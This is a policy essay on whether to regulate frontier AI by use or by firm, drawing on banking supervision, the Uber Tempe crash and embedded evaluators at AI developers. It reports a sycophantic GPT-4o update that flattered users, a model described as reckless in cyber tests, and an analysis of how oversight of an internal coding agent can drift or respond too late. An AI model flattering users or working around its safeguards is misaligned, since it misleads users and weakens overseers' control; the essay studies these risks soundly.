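They also doubt that legislators can list the important uses in advance. General-purpose models keep acquiring abilities, and some future uses may belong to kinds of business or science that do not exist yet. Any rule about the right way to use AI tends to preserve current assumptions about how people should work.

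Ball and Ramakrishnan's last objection is that a use-based law can burden much of the economy, while only five to ten American firms develop frontier AI. HB 1709 defined a decision so broadly that it could include small choices on the way to a larger one. They imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The network's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, so the business might have to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan. It might have to do the same after asking a language model to help with the job description. They expect such duties to discourage some companies from using AI and lead others to leave decisions about it to senior managers, although new technologies usually spread better when many people can experiment.

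The example is not ideal, because Ball and Ramakrishnan say elsewhere that the bill exempted small businesses. A larger employer could have faced the same problem, though it could have argued that the network's algorithm was not a "substantial factor" in whom it hired. But the bill was still worded loosely enough to make the worry reasonable. Ball and Ramakrishnan do accept that some such rules are warranted, and that impact assessments might be prudent for a bank or insurer that uses AI to decide on loans or claims.

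### What only the deployer knows

The best reply to these objections is that only the deployer knows the permissions, people and stakes involved. The model's developer may not know whether a pharmacist checks the labels, how many patients take dangerous drugs, or whether the dispensing machines can be overridden. The deployer can also limit the harm from a flaw it has not detected. The partner in the cybersecurity tests did not need to know that Mythos 5 was reckless in order to disconnect the test environment from the internet.

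Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that a company which greatly increases a model's capabilities is best placed to take at least some responsibility for the risks. Product liability and consumer protection laws often require this already. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers help by explaining what their own tests covered, but concede that it is hard to pick out the relevant companies from so many.

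A legislature could narrow the burden by basing coverage on a system's permissions instead of its purpose. The rule might cover any AI system that can, without a person's approval, take an action that is hard to reverse. It would cover the unstaffed pharmacy but not an employer that used AI only to draft a job description. Legislators also would not have to predict every use, because the rule would cover an agent that could delete records, whatever its purpose. But it would miss systems that only give advice, even where the people who receive the advice approve everything without reading it.

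Deployers also depend on information from others. A company that built a product on Anthropic's Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could not have seen that some of its requests were going to the wrong servers. It might have noticed worse answers, but Anthropic itself took weeks to find the cause. Closer monitoring would help, but it would expose more of what people type into these products.

Rules for deployments are also hard to enforce against a deployer that wants to evade them. *Beyond Training* reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use, and finds that 15 rely on technology that major providers already run. But it considers none of them adequate against a highly capable state that deploys a model itself. A deployer can lie about which model it is running. If fine-tuning removes a model's own controls, those applied by a cloud platform may still work, but only while the model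 runs on that platform.

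## The argument for regulating the firm

Since only a few companies develop frontier AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan would start with them rather than with the many that deploy it. *Entity-based regulation* applies to a company because of some feature of the company, such as its size or spending, and covers the company's activities as a whole. Their case for it rests on four premises:

1. Features of a model, such as its training computation, are poor proxies for risk and quickly go out of date.
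2. Some serious risks are not features of any model.
3. A developer's riskiness can change at any time, like a bank's, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after its maker has shipped it.
4. Companies are easier to delimit than models.

They conclude that a law on frontier AI should generally determine whom it covers by features of companies, and should treat models as one part of what a company does. They do not present this as the only way to regulate AI, and their argument does not cover narrow systems such as facial recognition.

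### Testing the premises

There is good evidence for the first premise. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had shown models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially dangerous. Most supporters of California's SB 1047 defended the figure as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. But OpenAI's smaller o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding just a few months after o1 was released. Fixed thresholds also catch more models as computation gets cheaper. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's 2023 threshold within months.

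This is a problem for fixed figures, but legislators can update them. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, recommend regular reviews and argue that training computation still tracks capability well. If two models use the same amount of computation to answer a question, the one with more training tends to do better. A definition can also adjust automatically as AI advances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to require a dynamic definition based on the capabilities that make models risky.

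Ball and Ramakrishnan have a good objection to triggers based directly on dangerous properties. If a company comes under the law by discovering that its model can help make a weapon, it has a reason not to test for that. A spending trigger avoids that incentive, but a dollar figure can go out of date too. If every developer's spending doubled each year, a company that spends $250 million now would reach $1 billion in two years without getting any closer to the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect legislators would need to revise a company-based trigger much less often than a model-based one. This is plausible, but nobody has tried a company-based trigger for long enough to know.

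The second premise is clearly true. A thief might steal a training method and let a foreign government build its own powerful models. An employee might sabotage critical safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that has a highly capable agent with no knowledge of secret biological data and a much weaker model with some. Each might look fairly safe in tests, but someone could do great harm by using them together.

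These cases are a reason to examine the firm, but not necessarily to use a feature of the firm to trigger regulation. A single model trained above a threshold can trigger a law that requires its developer to guard all its secrets and vet all its staff. Also, if the agent and the biological model belonged to different companies, an inspector could examine either company without finding the combination.

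To support the third premise, Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast banks with drug companies. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, while little that a drug company does will affect pills already in the pharmacy. The faults in Claude's servers and the old instructions in Grok's prompt resemble the bank's failure, since both products changed quickly while their models' parameters apparently stayed the same. Failures can also spread within a developer. A misaligned model might help train its successors or monitor the company's security, and an inspector who looked at only one product would miss this.

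The contrast with drugs is a matter of degree, because drug regulators inspect factories as well as drugs. A model with published weights is more like a shipped drug than a bank account, since the developer can no longer change it. Deployers change their products too, so the third premise supports continuous supervision of both developers and deployers.

The fourth premise appears in an earlier paper by one of the two authors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that developers adjust their models' weights almost weekly, and that continual learning could make "the model" an even less useful concept. The corporation is much more stable. But a regulator has to measure whatever feature brings a company under the law, as well as identify where the company begins and ends.

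### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer two sample clauses for a statute. The first defines covered research as work on advanced models that use extensive, diverse data and are meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning or adaptability at least comparable to a typical person's. The second covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. A company that spent $700 million last year and has budgeted $1.2 billion for this year would have to comply, while a carmaker that spent $3 billion on software that can only steer cars probably would not.

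The definition of a covered firm still depends on a description of its models. Officials might have to decide whether a model for household robots performs a wide enough range of tasks to count. This is less of a problem than deciding whether each model is covered, because the answer matters only for companies whose total spending is near the threshold.

Accounting is another difficulty. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if developers could leave out discarded work, they could hide substantial parts of a project from regulators. It recommends itemized accounts of all a project's costs, except those of existing open resources and of work done only to reduce risks to society. Suppose a company spends $1.15 billion and labels $200 million of it as safety research. If regulators accept the label, the company's counted spending falls to $950 million and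 it escapes the law. But research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product, so the label would be hard to check.

Legislators could simplify the accounting by counting only spending on computation. They could also use a hybrid like SB 53, which identifies companies by their models. One version described by Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover any developer that had trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, or with computation costing at least $100 million. A developer that met this test but spent only $600 million a year on research would be covered by the hybrid and not by the $1 billion trigger. The hybrid keeps some of the weaknesses of counting computation, but it would let regulators address problems such as insider sabotage.

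### Disclosure without defining a "new model"

A law that requires a report on every new model must define "new." Requiring a full report after every small change to a model or its scaffold would be absurd, but a narrower definition might miss changes that matter.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports instead. At fixed intervals, a company would disclose whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and what tests and precautions it had used. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or add a substantial risk of severe harm. This would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

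Suppose a developer makes 40 small updates in three months, and together they double a model's success rate on hacking tests. It might be that no single update counts as a new model, but the company would have to mention the improvement in its quarterly report. By then, the public could still have been using the improved model for almost three months. Someone would also have to decide which capabilities are "major" and which gains are "substantial". Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these measurement problems would remain, but they are right that it is more useful to argue about them than about the definition of a model.

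A law with the hybrid trigger could require the same regular reports as one with a spending trigger. The reports therefore support giving duties to firms, whichever way the law chooses those firms.

### Objections and replies

One worry is that a developer would split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that legal remedies already exist and that there are so few companies at the frontier that an attempt to cheat would be obvious. This reply succeeds, because three subsidiaries that each spend $400 million for the same owner would be easy to spot. It does not settle disputes over what counts as research, which could arise even if a company was honest.

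The objection that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller firms is much harder to answer. Ball expects that a capability that is expensive now will cost about a tenth as much within a year. At that rate, one that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in two years, far below any threshold meant to spare small companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Newsom's request, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build hugely influential models. It advises against generic thresholds for developers, partly because a measure such as head count could miss Anthropic and OpenAI but catch a huge company in another industry that is only exploring AI. A threshold for spending on frontier research largely avoids catching such companies, but it could still miss a small, efficient developer.

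Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the most advanced developers would still pose distinctive risks, which society would need to understand. That is a reason to keep regulating those developers, but it doesn't address the risks from others. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that "we do not have any very good answer" to the risks from systems behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms were involved, a second entity-based law might cover them. Otherwise, restrictions on possessing and using powerful models might become necessary, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without intensive international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

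Regulating the firm is also less effective once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can neither recall nor easily monitor them. Ball calls the solution "unclear" and thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models probably outweighed the additional risks. Goemans and colleagues also list open weights among the limits of regulating organizations. A law could still require a company to test a model before publishing it, or even forbid publication.

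Goemans and colleagues also warn that licenses and other entry requirements may favor established companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a high threshold spares startups. That is true, but a challenger that spends $900 million a year might hesitate to grow past it. How much this matters depends on the duties, which they leave open, from simple disclosure to the intensive oversight that nuclear power plants receive. Their reply works well if a growing company only has to publish reports, but is much weaker if the company needs a license just as it becomes a serious rival to the leaders.

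The last objection is that companies may comply only on paper. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention independent auditors and a chief risk officer who reports to the board, but a company could have both and still ignore their advice. Goemans and colleagues accept that oversight of organizations can turn into a box-ticking exercise, and recommend combining it with more targeted rules.

Banking shows how hard it is to judge a firm's management from outside. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve rated about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets as well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. The Fed had also changed its rating system, so the increase does not show that management improved. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August two other federal regulators told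 bank examiners to focus on material financial risks. AI inspectors would find it harder to focus on the most important risks, because there is no agreed measure of how close a developer is to causing a catastrophe.

### Firms and activities in finance

Financial regulators have long argued about whether to regulate firms or activities. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, classify rules by what they constrain. An activity-based rule, such as an operating standard for payment services, limits one activity regardless of what else a company does. An entity-based rule limits a combination of activities within a company. A minimum capital requirement is entity-based because it links how a bank funds itself to how risky its lending is.

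This distinction differs slightly from Ball and Ramakrishnan's, which is mainly about what triggers regulation. Borio and colleagues count a cap on mortgages relative to house prices as activity-based even if it applies only to banks. If the cap doesn't cover other lenders, borrowers may move to them.

Entity-based rules are most useful when activities are dangerous in combination. Suppose a company has $10 billion in cash, and its derivatives and securities lending businesses could each need $6 billion in a crisis. The company could afford either, but would be $2 billion short if both needed the money at once. Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz (2019), in *Regulating Entities and Activities*, write that the insurer AIG nearly failed in 2008 because of how its derivatives and securities lending interacted. The investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers used several kinds of short-term borrowing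 to fund mortgage investments that were hard to sell. A regulator who examined each activity separately could have missed the danger, and someone who tests an AI developer's two models separately could make the same mistake.

Borio and colleagues recommend activity-based rules when disrupting an activity is itself the danger and regulators can limit that danger without considering the rest of the company. They recommend entity-based rules when the danger is that a company with several activities will fail. Regulators can also use both, as when they limit risky mortgages and require banks to hold capital.

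A diagram from the IMF (2014) shows that an activity can move to another type of company if regulators cover only one type, and that companies can switch to a different activity if regulators cover only one activity. In AI, a rule for billion-dollar developers would miss risky fine-tuning that moved to small contractors, while a rule for such fine-tuning would miss a developer that achieved the same result with a scaffold.

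After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of leading financial regulators. The council can designate a company that is not a bank as "systemically important" if its troubles could threaten the financial system. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company under additional rules. Kress and colleagues argue that such companies are much easier to identify in advance than dangerous activities are, although experts disagree about how to weigh a company's size against its debts and connections.

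The council designated AIG, Prudential Financial, General Electric Capital Corporation and MetLife, but all four later lost the label. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that no company has received it in over a decade. In March 2026 the council proposed to look at activities first and designate a company only if that approach could not deal with the risk or had failed to. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the council would also have to compare costs and benefits and consider how likely the company was to get into serious financial trouble. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) describes the proposal as largely a return to the first Trump administration's policy, which the Biden administration had replaced.

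The council has not had much success with activity-based regulation either. It can only recommend that other agencies regulate an activity. Kress and colleagues found that the council used this power just once in its first several years, when it proposed reforms to money market funds in 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a less aggressive version. Kress and colleagues argue that American financial regulation is too fragmented for activity-based rules to work well, because different agencies oversee companies engaged in the same activity.

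Some regulators still favor entity-based rules. *Fintech regulation* (2021), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that there is a strong case for relying more on such rules, including for big technology companies that move into finance.

The council's history is a reason not to make regulators build a separate case against each AI developer. Each decision can take a long time, and a new administration can change the procedure. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger is more like the rule for American banks, which automatically face extra scrutiny once they have $250 billion in assets. Such a rule is simpler to apply, but it misses dangerous firms below the threshold.

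### The best trigger may not contain the hazard

Two claims about firms are easy to confuse. One is that the firm is the best trigger for regulation, because its features are a good way to decide whom a law should cover. The other is that the firm contains the hazard, so an inspector who examined it thoroughly would find the causes. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a reasonable case for the first claim in frontier AI, but their examples support the second only when the causes lie within one company.

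| Hazard | Who would a $1 billion trigger cover? | Would examining that company reveal the causes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief copies a secret training method | The developer | Mostly |
| Two models at one developer are dangerous together | The developer | Yes |
| A stranger removes the refusals from a published model | The original developer, if it spends enough | In part |
| A pharmacy with no staff prints wrong dosage labels | Perhaps the model's developer, but not the pharmacy | Mostly not |
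| Thousands of passengers' agents hold airline seats they will not use | Perhaps some of the agents' developers | No |

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most widely used AI systems to be controlled mainly by frontier developers, or by companies they delegate control to. If so, more hazards would lie within the firms that the law covers. But agents from two frontier developers could still interact badly, and neither developer's records alone would be enough to explain what happened.

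Supporters of entity-based regulation in finance recognize the same limit. Kress and colleagues argue that only activity-based rules can address the risk that many firms will invest or manage risk in similar ways. Borio and colleagues add that rules for individual firms can make a crisis worse. When markets fall, mutual funds that must keep enough cash may all hoard it or sell assets at once, which makes prices fall further.

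The $1 billion trigger could still be useful in the airline example. If it covered the developers behind most of the passengers' agents, a regulator could order them to limit how many seats an agent may hold. But an inspector who had examined only one of those developers could not tell that the limit was needed.

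## What examining a firm can reveal

Examining a whole AI developer, and not only its models, can reveal who approves changes, how long warnings go unanswered, and which rules people have stopped following. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explored how much an outsider could learn from public documents alone. They imagined a typical frontier developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The agent can change the company's software and infrastructure, possibly including the programs that train and test AI models. Carlucci and colleagues asked how people at the company might lose the ability to limit, check, undo or stop those changes in time to prevent serious harm.

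They assumed the company already had reasonable safeguards. Software monitored the agent, people normally reviewed its code before adding it to the company's own, and staff could report concerns. They asked whether serious risks would remain anyway.

### Three methods and one imaginary company

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA, the method that the home insurer's case illustrated, together with two others:

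| Method | What the analyst starts with | What the analyst asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | The plan for running the system | Is the plan complete and consistent? |
| STPA | A map of who controls what | When would a command, or the lack of one, be dangerous? |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Everyday tasks and how they depend on each other | Could ordinary variation wear down safeguards that work? |

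STECA comes from a 2015 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers can use it before a system exists, when all they have is a description of who will be in charge of what. They check that someone has the authority to do each job and gets feedback on the results, that the assigned responsibilities cover the hazards, and that people whose jobs overlap will coordinate.

AI developers do not publish a description of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one. They combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other company reports and current law. When these sources did not address a governance question, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing. They then searched research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts for signs of whether companies meet the plan's requirements in practice. They treated any requirement they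 could not check as something companies should disclose.

They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The published material is fairly detailed about access controls, monitoring and code review, but much vaguer about who sets the policies behind them. Four jobs had no named owner:

- keeping the access policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarizing them every quarter
- pausing or restricting the AI
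- reporting incidents

California's SB 53 requires the risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders ought to be able to find out who is responsible for them.

The documents also describe tools that limit what the agent may do, but they don't name anyone who decides on the limits. Code reviewers judge one change at a time, so they could easily miss a gradual loosening of the limits. Suppose a company grants 12 temporary exceptions to its rules each month and cancels eight. After a year, 48 are still in force. Each may have been reasonable, but nobody is responsible for judging whether 48 is too many.

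A senior executive can let people inside the company use a model before its full safety audit, but the documents name nobody with matching authority to cut back its use. If something went wrong on a Sunday night, staff might first have to work out whose decision it was.

Carlucci and colleagues note that a company may assign a job even if its public documents don't show it. Their imaginary developer also combines three companies, so a job could look covered when only one of them assigns it, and a regulator cannot tell from the list of gaps which company to question.

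The STPA part focused on the hazard that a company's safeguards do not match the abilities of the model it is using. One unsafe control action is the safety team shutting the agent down too late. The team might see the need at once but have to wait for approval, or the warning might sit in a queue. OpenAI has reported that its reviews of internal coding agents take about 30 minutes. An agent that made one change a minute would make about 30 changes in that time, so the right response could come too late even if no one was careless.

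### Safeguards that drift together

FRAM, which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, deals with slower changes. The analyst lists the tasks that make up the work and what each needs from the others, such as information, time or instructions. The analyst then asks what would happen if several tasks were at the weak end of their acceptable range at once.

Of the several patterns Carlucci and colleagues describe, the most worrying may be "correlated control drift". The people who set policies and permissions affect the engineers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring all at once. Under pressure to work faster, they grant exceptions and remove alerts that rarely find anything. The agent writes more code each month, but the number of reviewers stays the same. All the safeguards weaken together because the same pressure affects them all.

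Suppose a company has three independent safeguards that each catch 90% of harmful changes, so that one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each catches only 80%, eight in 1,000 get through. The manager in charge of any one safeguard would see its misses double, although the company as a whole misses eight times as many harmful changes.

Another pattern resembles the home insurer's problem, because a new model can arrive overnight while the monitoring is still designed for the old one. In a third pattern, people gradually come to judge the agent's later work against the code and tests it wrote earlier. Any consistent bias in the agent would then be built into the tests that should catch it.

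### The limits of public documents

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that any of these hazards occurs in practice. The problem is most serious for FRAM, because Hollnagel designed it for studying how people actually work, whereas the public documents only describe how they are supposed to work. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is not much use for studying an AI that deliberately works against its safeguards.

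They write that all three methods produced findings that would not have come from analyzing models alone. For the missing owners, this is true almost by definition, since testing a model cannot reveal who is allowed to pause it. But they did not try a simpler method, such as giving an experienced auditor a checklist. The auditor might have asked about the missing authority on the first morning, although I doubt a checklist would have found the drift.

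The analysis is limited to the company itself. If a thief copies a model, the company's loss of valuable property counts as a loss. Carlucci and colleagues leave out the harm the thief could do to society with the model, to keep the analysis manageable. A company that used the same boundary might accept a risk because other people would bear most of the harm, which is another reason for a regulator to specify the losses itself.

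Carlucci and colleagues also recommend that companies disclose both a description of their controls and figures collected over time. A good description can establish who has authority over what. Drift shows up only in the figures, which include the delay between an alert and a response, the number and age of exceptions, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Some of these could help an attacker, so companies would publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

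### A death in Tempe

Real accidents are a better test of whether organizations cause harm. On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture.

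Parts of the system clearly failed. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB's finding that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was looking down. The software and the operator were each supposed to make up for the other's mistakes, so this was an interaction failure, but it was not an emergent hazard.

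Uber had also removed some of its safeguards. Less than five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which was incompatible with Uber's system. A camera inside the car filmed the operator, but the NTSB found that Uber rarely checked such recordings.

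This is strong evidence that the organization made a death more likely, though better management was not the only remedy. Uber told investigators that its later software would have recognized Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, better software could have saved her even with a distracted operator. But Uber made that claim after it knew what the software had missed. Before the crash, an inspector could have asked for the safety plan and counted the people in the car without knowing about the software's flaw.

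An inspector who visited once a year on a random date would have had less than a 42% chance of arriving between the staffing cut and the crash, when they could have noticed the missing operator.

### An update that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

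OpenAI's update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that each change had "looked beneficial individually" but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. One change rewarded the model in training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal.

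This looks like an emergent hazard, but the evidence is weak. The thumbs-up reward might have caused most of the problem by itself. To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with each change alone and compare them with the combined version.

OpenAI tested the combined version before release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company told testers to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off". But the company had also tried the update on a sample of users, and it decided to go ahead because they liked it. The new training reward also depended on users' approval, so a model that had learned to flatter users was likely to do well in that trial.

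Anyone who tested the model for flattery could probably have found the fault without knowing anything about OpenAI. Examining the company helps explain why it had no such test and why it gave its testers' doubts so little weight. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems like this even when users' ratings look good.

The public knows most of this because OpenAI chose to explain it. In Tempe, an independent agency had the legal power to investigate. No agency with comparable powers routinely investigates AI companies, so outsiders mostly depend on what the companies agree to show them.

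### Auditors, supervisors and guests

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that outside experts use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit, which would miss later changes, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

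Regulators usually supervise the largest banks continuously. Supervisors can demand almost any document, question staff and order changes, and they get to know one company well enough to notice when its practices get worse. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Even they could not read everything, so they relied partly on the bank to tell them what mattered. Supervisors who spend years with one company may also come to share its point of view.

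AI companies have recently begun inviting evaluators to work inside them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses dangers that arise while the company uses it internally, and that many risks depend on the procedures around a model. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Uber case supports the point about procedures.

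Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four assessors and narrower access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out two of the agreements. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

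| Arrangement | What the outsiders can examine | Limits on what they publish | What they could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and whatever staff tell them | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories | Decisions that nobody records or mentions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, over four months | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently | Internal messages, and anything staff would say only in private |
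| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, over six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | Security, management, and tests outside the selection |

The other two OpenAI assessments are also narrow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's plan for METR to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and later to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

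Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

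These restrictions would matter in a case like the sycophantic update. Transluce could notice that OpenAI had no test for flattery if it was allowed to review the relevant tests. Apollo might hear from an employee that managers had overruled the testers. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo could not establish it another way, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined.

### Conclusions without the evidence

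METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewed data on computing, staffing and model performance, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

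An evaluator could not have learned this by testing one model. The work also gave METR grounds to question a judgment about risk. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

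Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic could not share the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

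Redactions had been much less of a problem earlier in the year, when METR studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The subject may explain the difference, because figures on computing, staffing and the pace of research are useful to competitors and are also some of the best evidence about how a firm works. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the later assessment, but the terms it announced in October allow redactions only in narrow categories.

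When readers cannot see the evidence, they have to trust the assessor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that readers should not trust METR because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. METR also published a finding that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid.

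The objections about size and authority are harder to answer. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's time. A team of 15 bank supervisors would do that much work in under two weeks. And if METR believes a model has crossed a warning threshold, it can say so publicly, but it cannot make Anthropic act.

Under Transluce's agreement, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some authority, will receive the full, unredacted findings, including any results on internal-only models. That could lead to a fix, but the public might never learn that there had been a problem.

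METR will now have worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to compare them. But its first OpenAI assessment covers a single training run and cannot show how the two companies' agents would interact.

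## Hazards that cross company boundaries

Two companies can each run a simple, sensible program and together produce an absurd result. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory needed a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

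The new copies belonged to two sellers, profnath and bordeebook. Eisen watched their prices and worked out the rules behind them (quoted in The Register, 2011). Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Both prices therefore rose by almost 27% a day (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268), and neither rule set an upper limit.

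When the cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91, bordeebook's rule would have priced the other at about $2.2 million, and ten more rounds would have raised that to about $23.7 million, which matches the actual peak. The price reached $23,698,655.93 on April 18, when profnath noticed and lowered its own price, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011).

Each rule made sense by itself. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* explains that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and needed a margin to cover buying one elsewhere if an order came in. If a person had been selling the only other copy at a fixed $40, profnath would have charged a steady $39.93, or bordeebook a steady $50.82. Whether prices rose depended on the product of the two multipliers, which neither seller could calculate from its own rule. If profnath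 had undercut its rival by 22% instead of 0.17%, prices would have drifted down.

So safe firms can form an unsafe system, although the only harm here was probably that the sellers were less likely to sell a book. The loop was also slow, because the programs seemed to check prices only once a day, according to Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*. If they had checked every minute, ten rounds would have taken ten minutes instead of ten days.

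A single company can sometimes prevent a hazard that crosses company boundaries. Both companies contributed to this problem, but either could have prevented it by giving its program a maximum price of, say, $500. Amazon could also have set a maximum for both programs.

### Three tiers of governance

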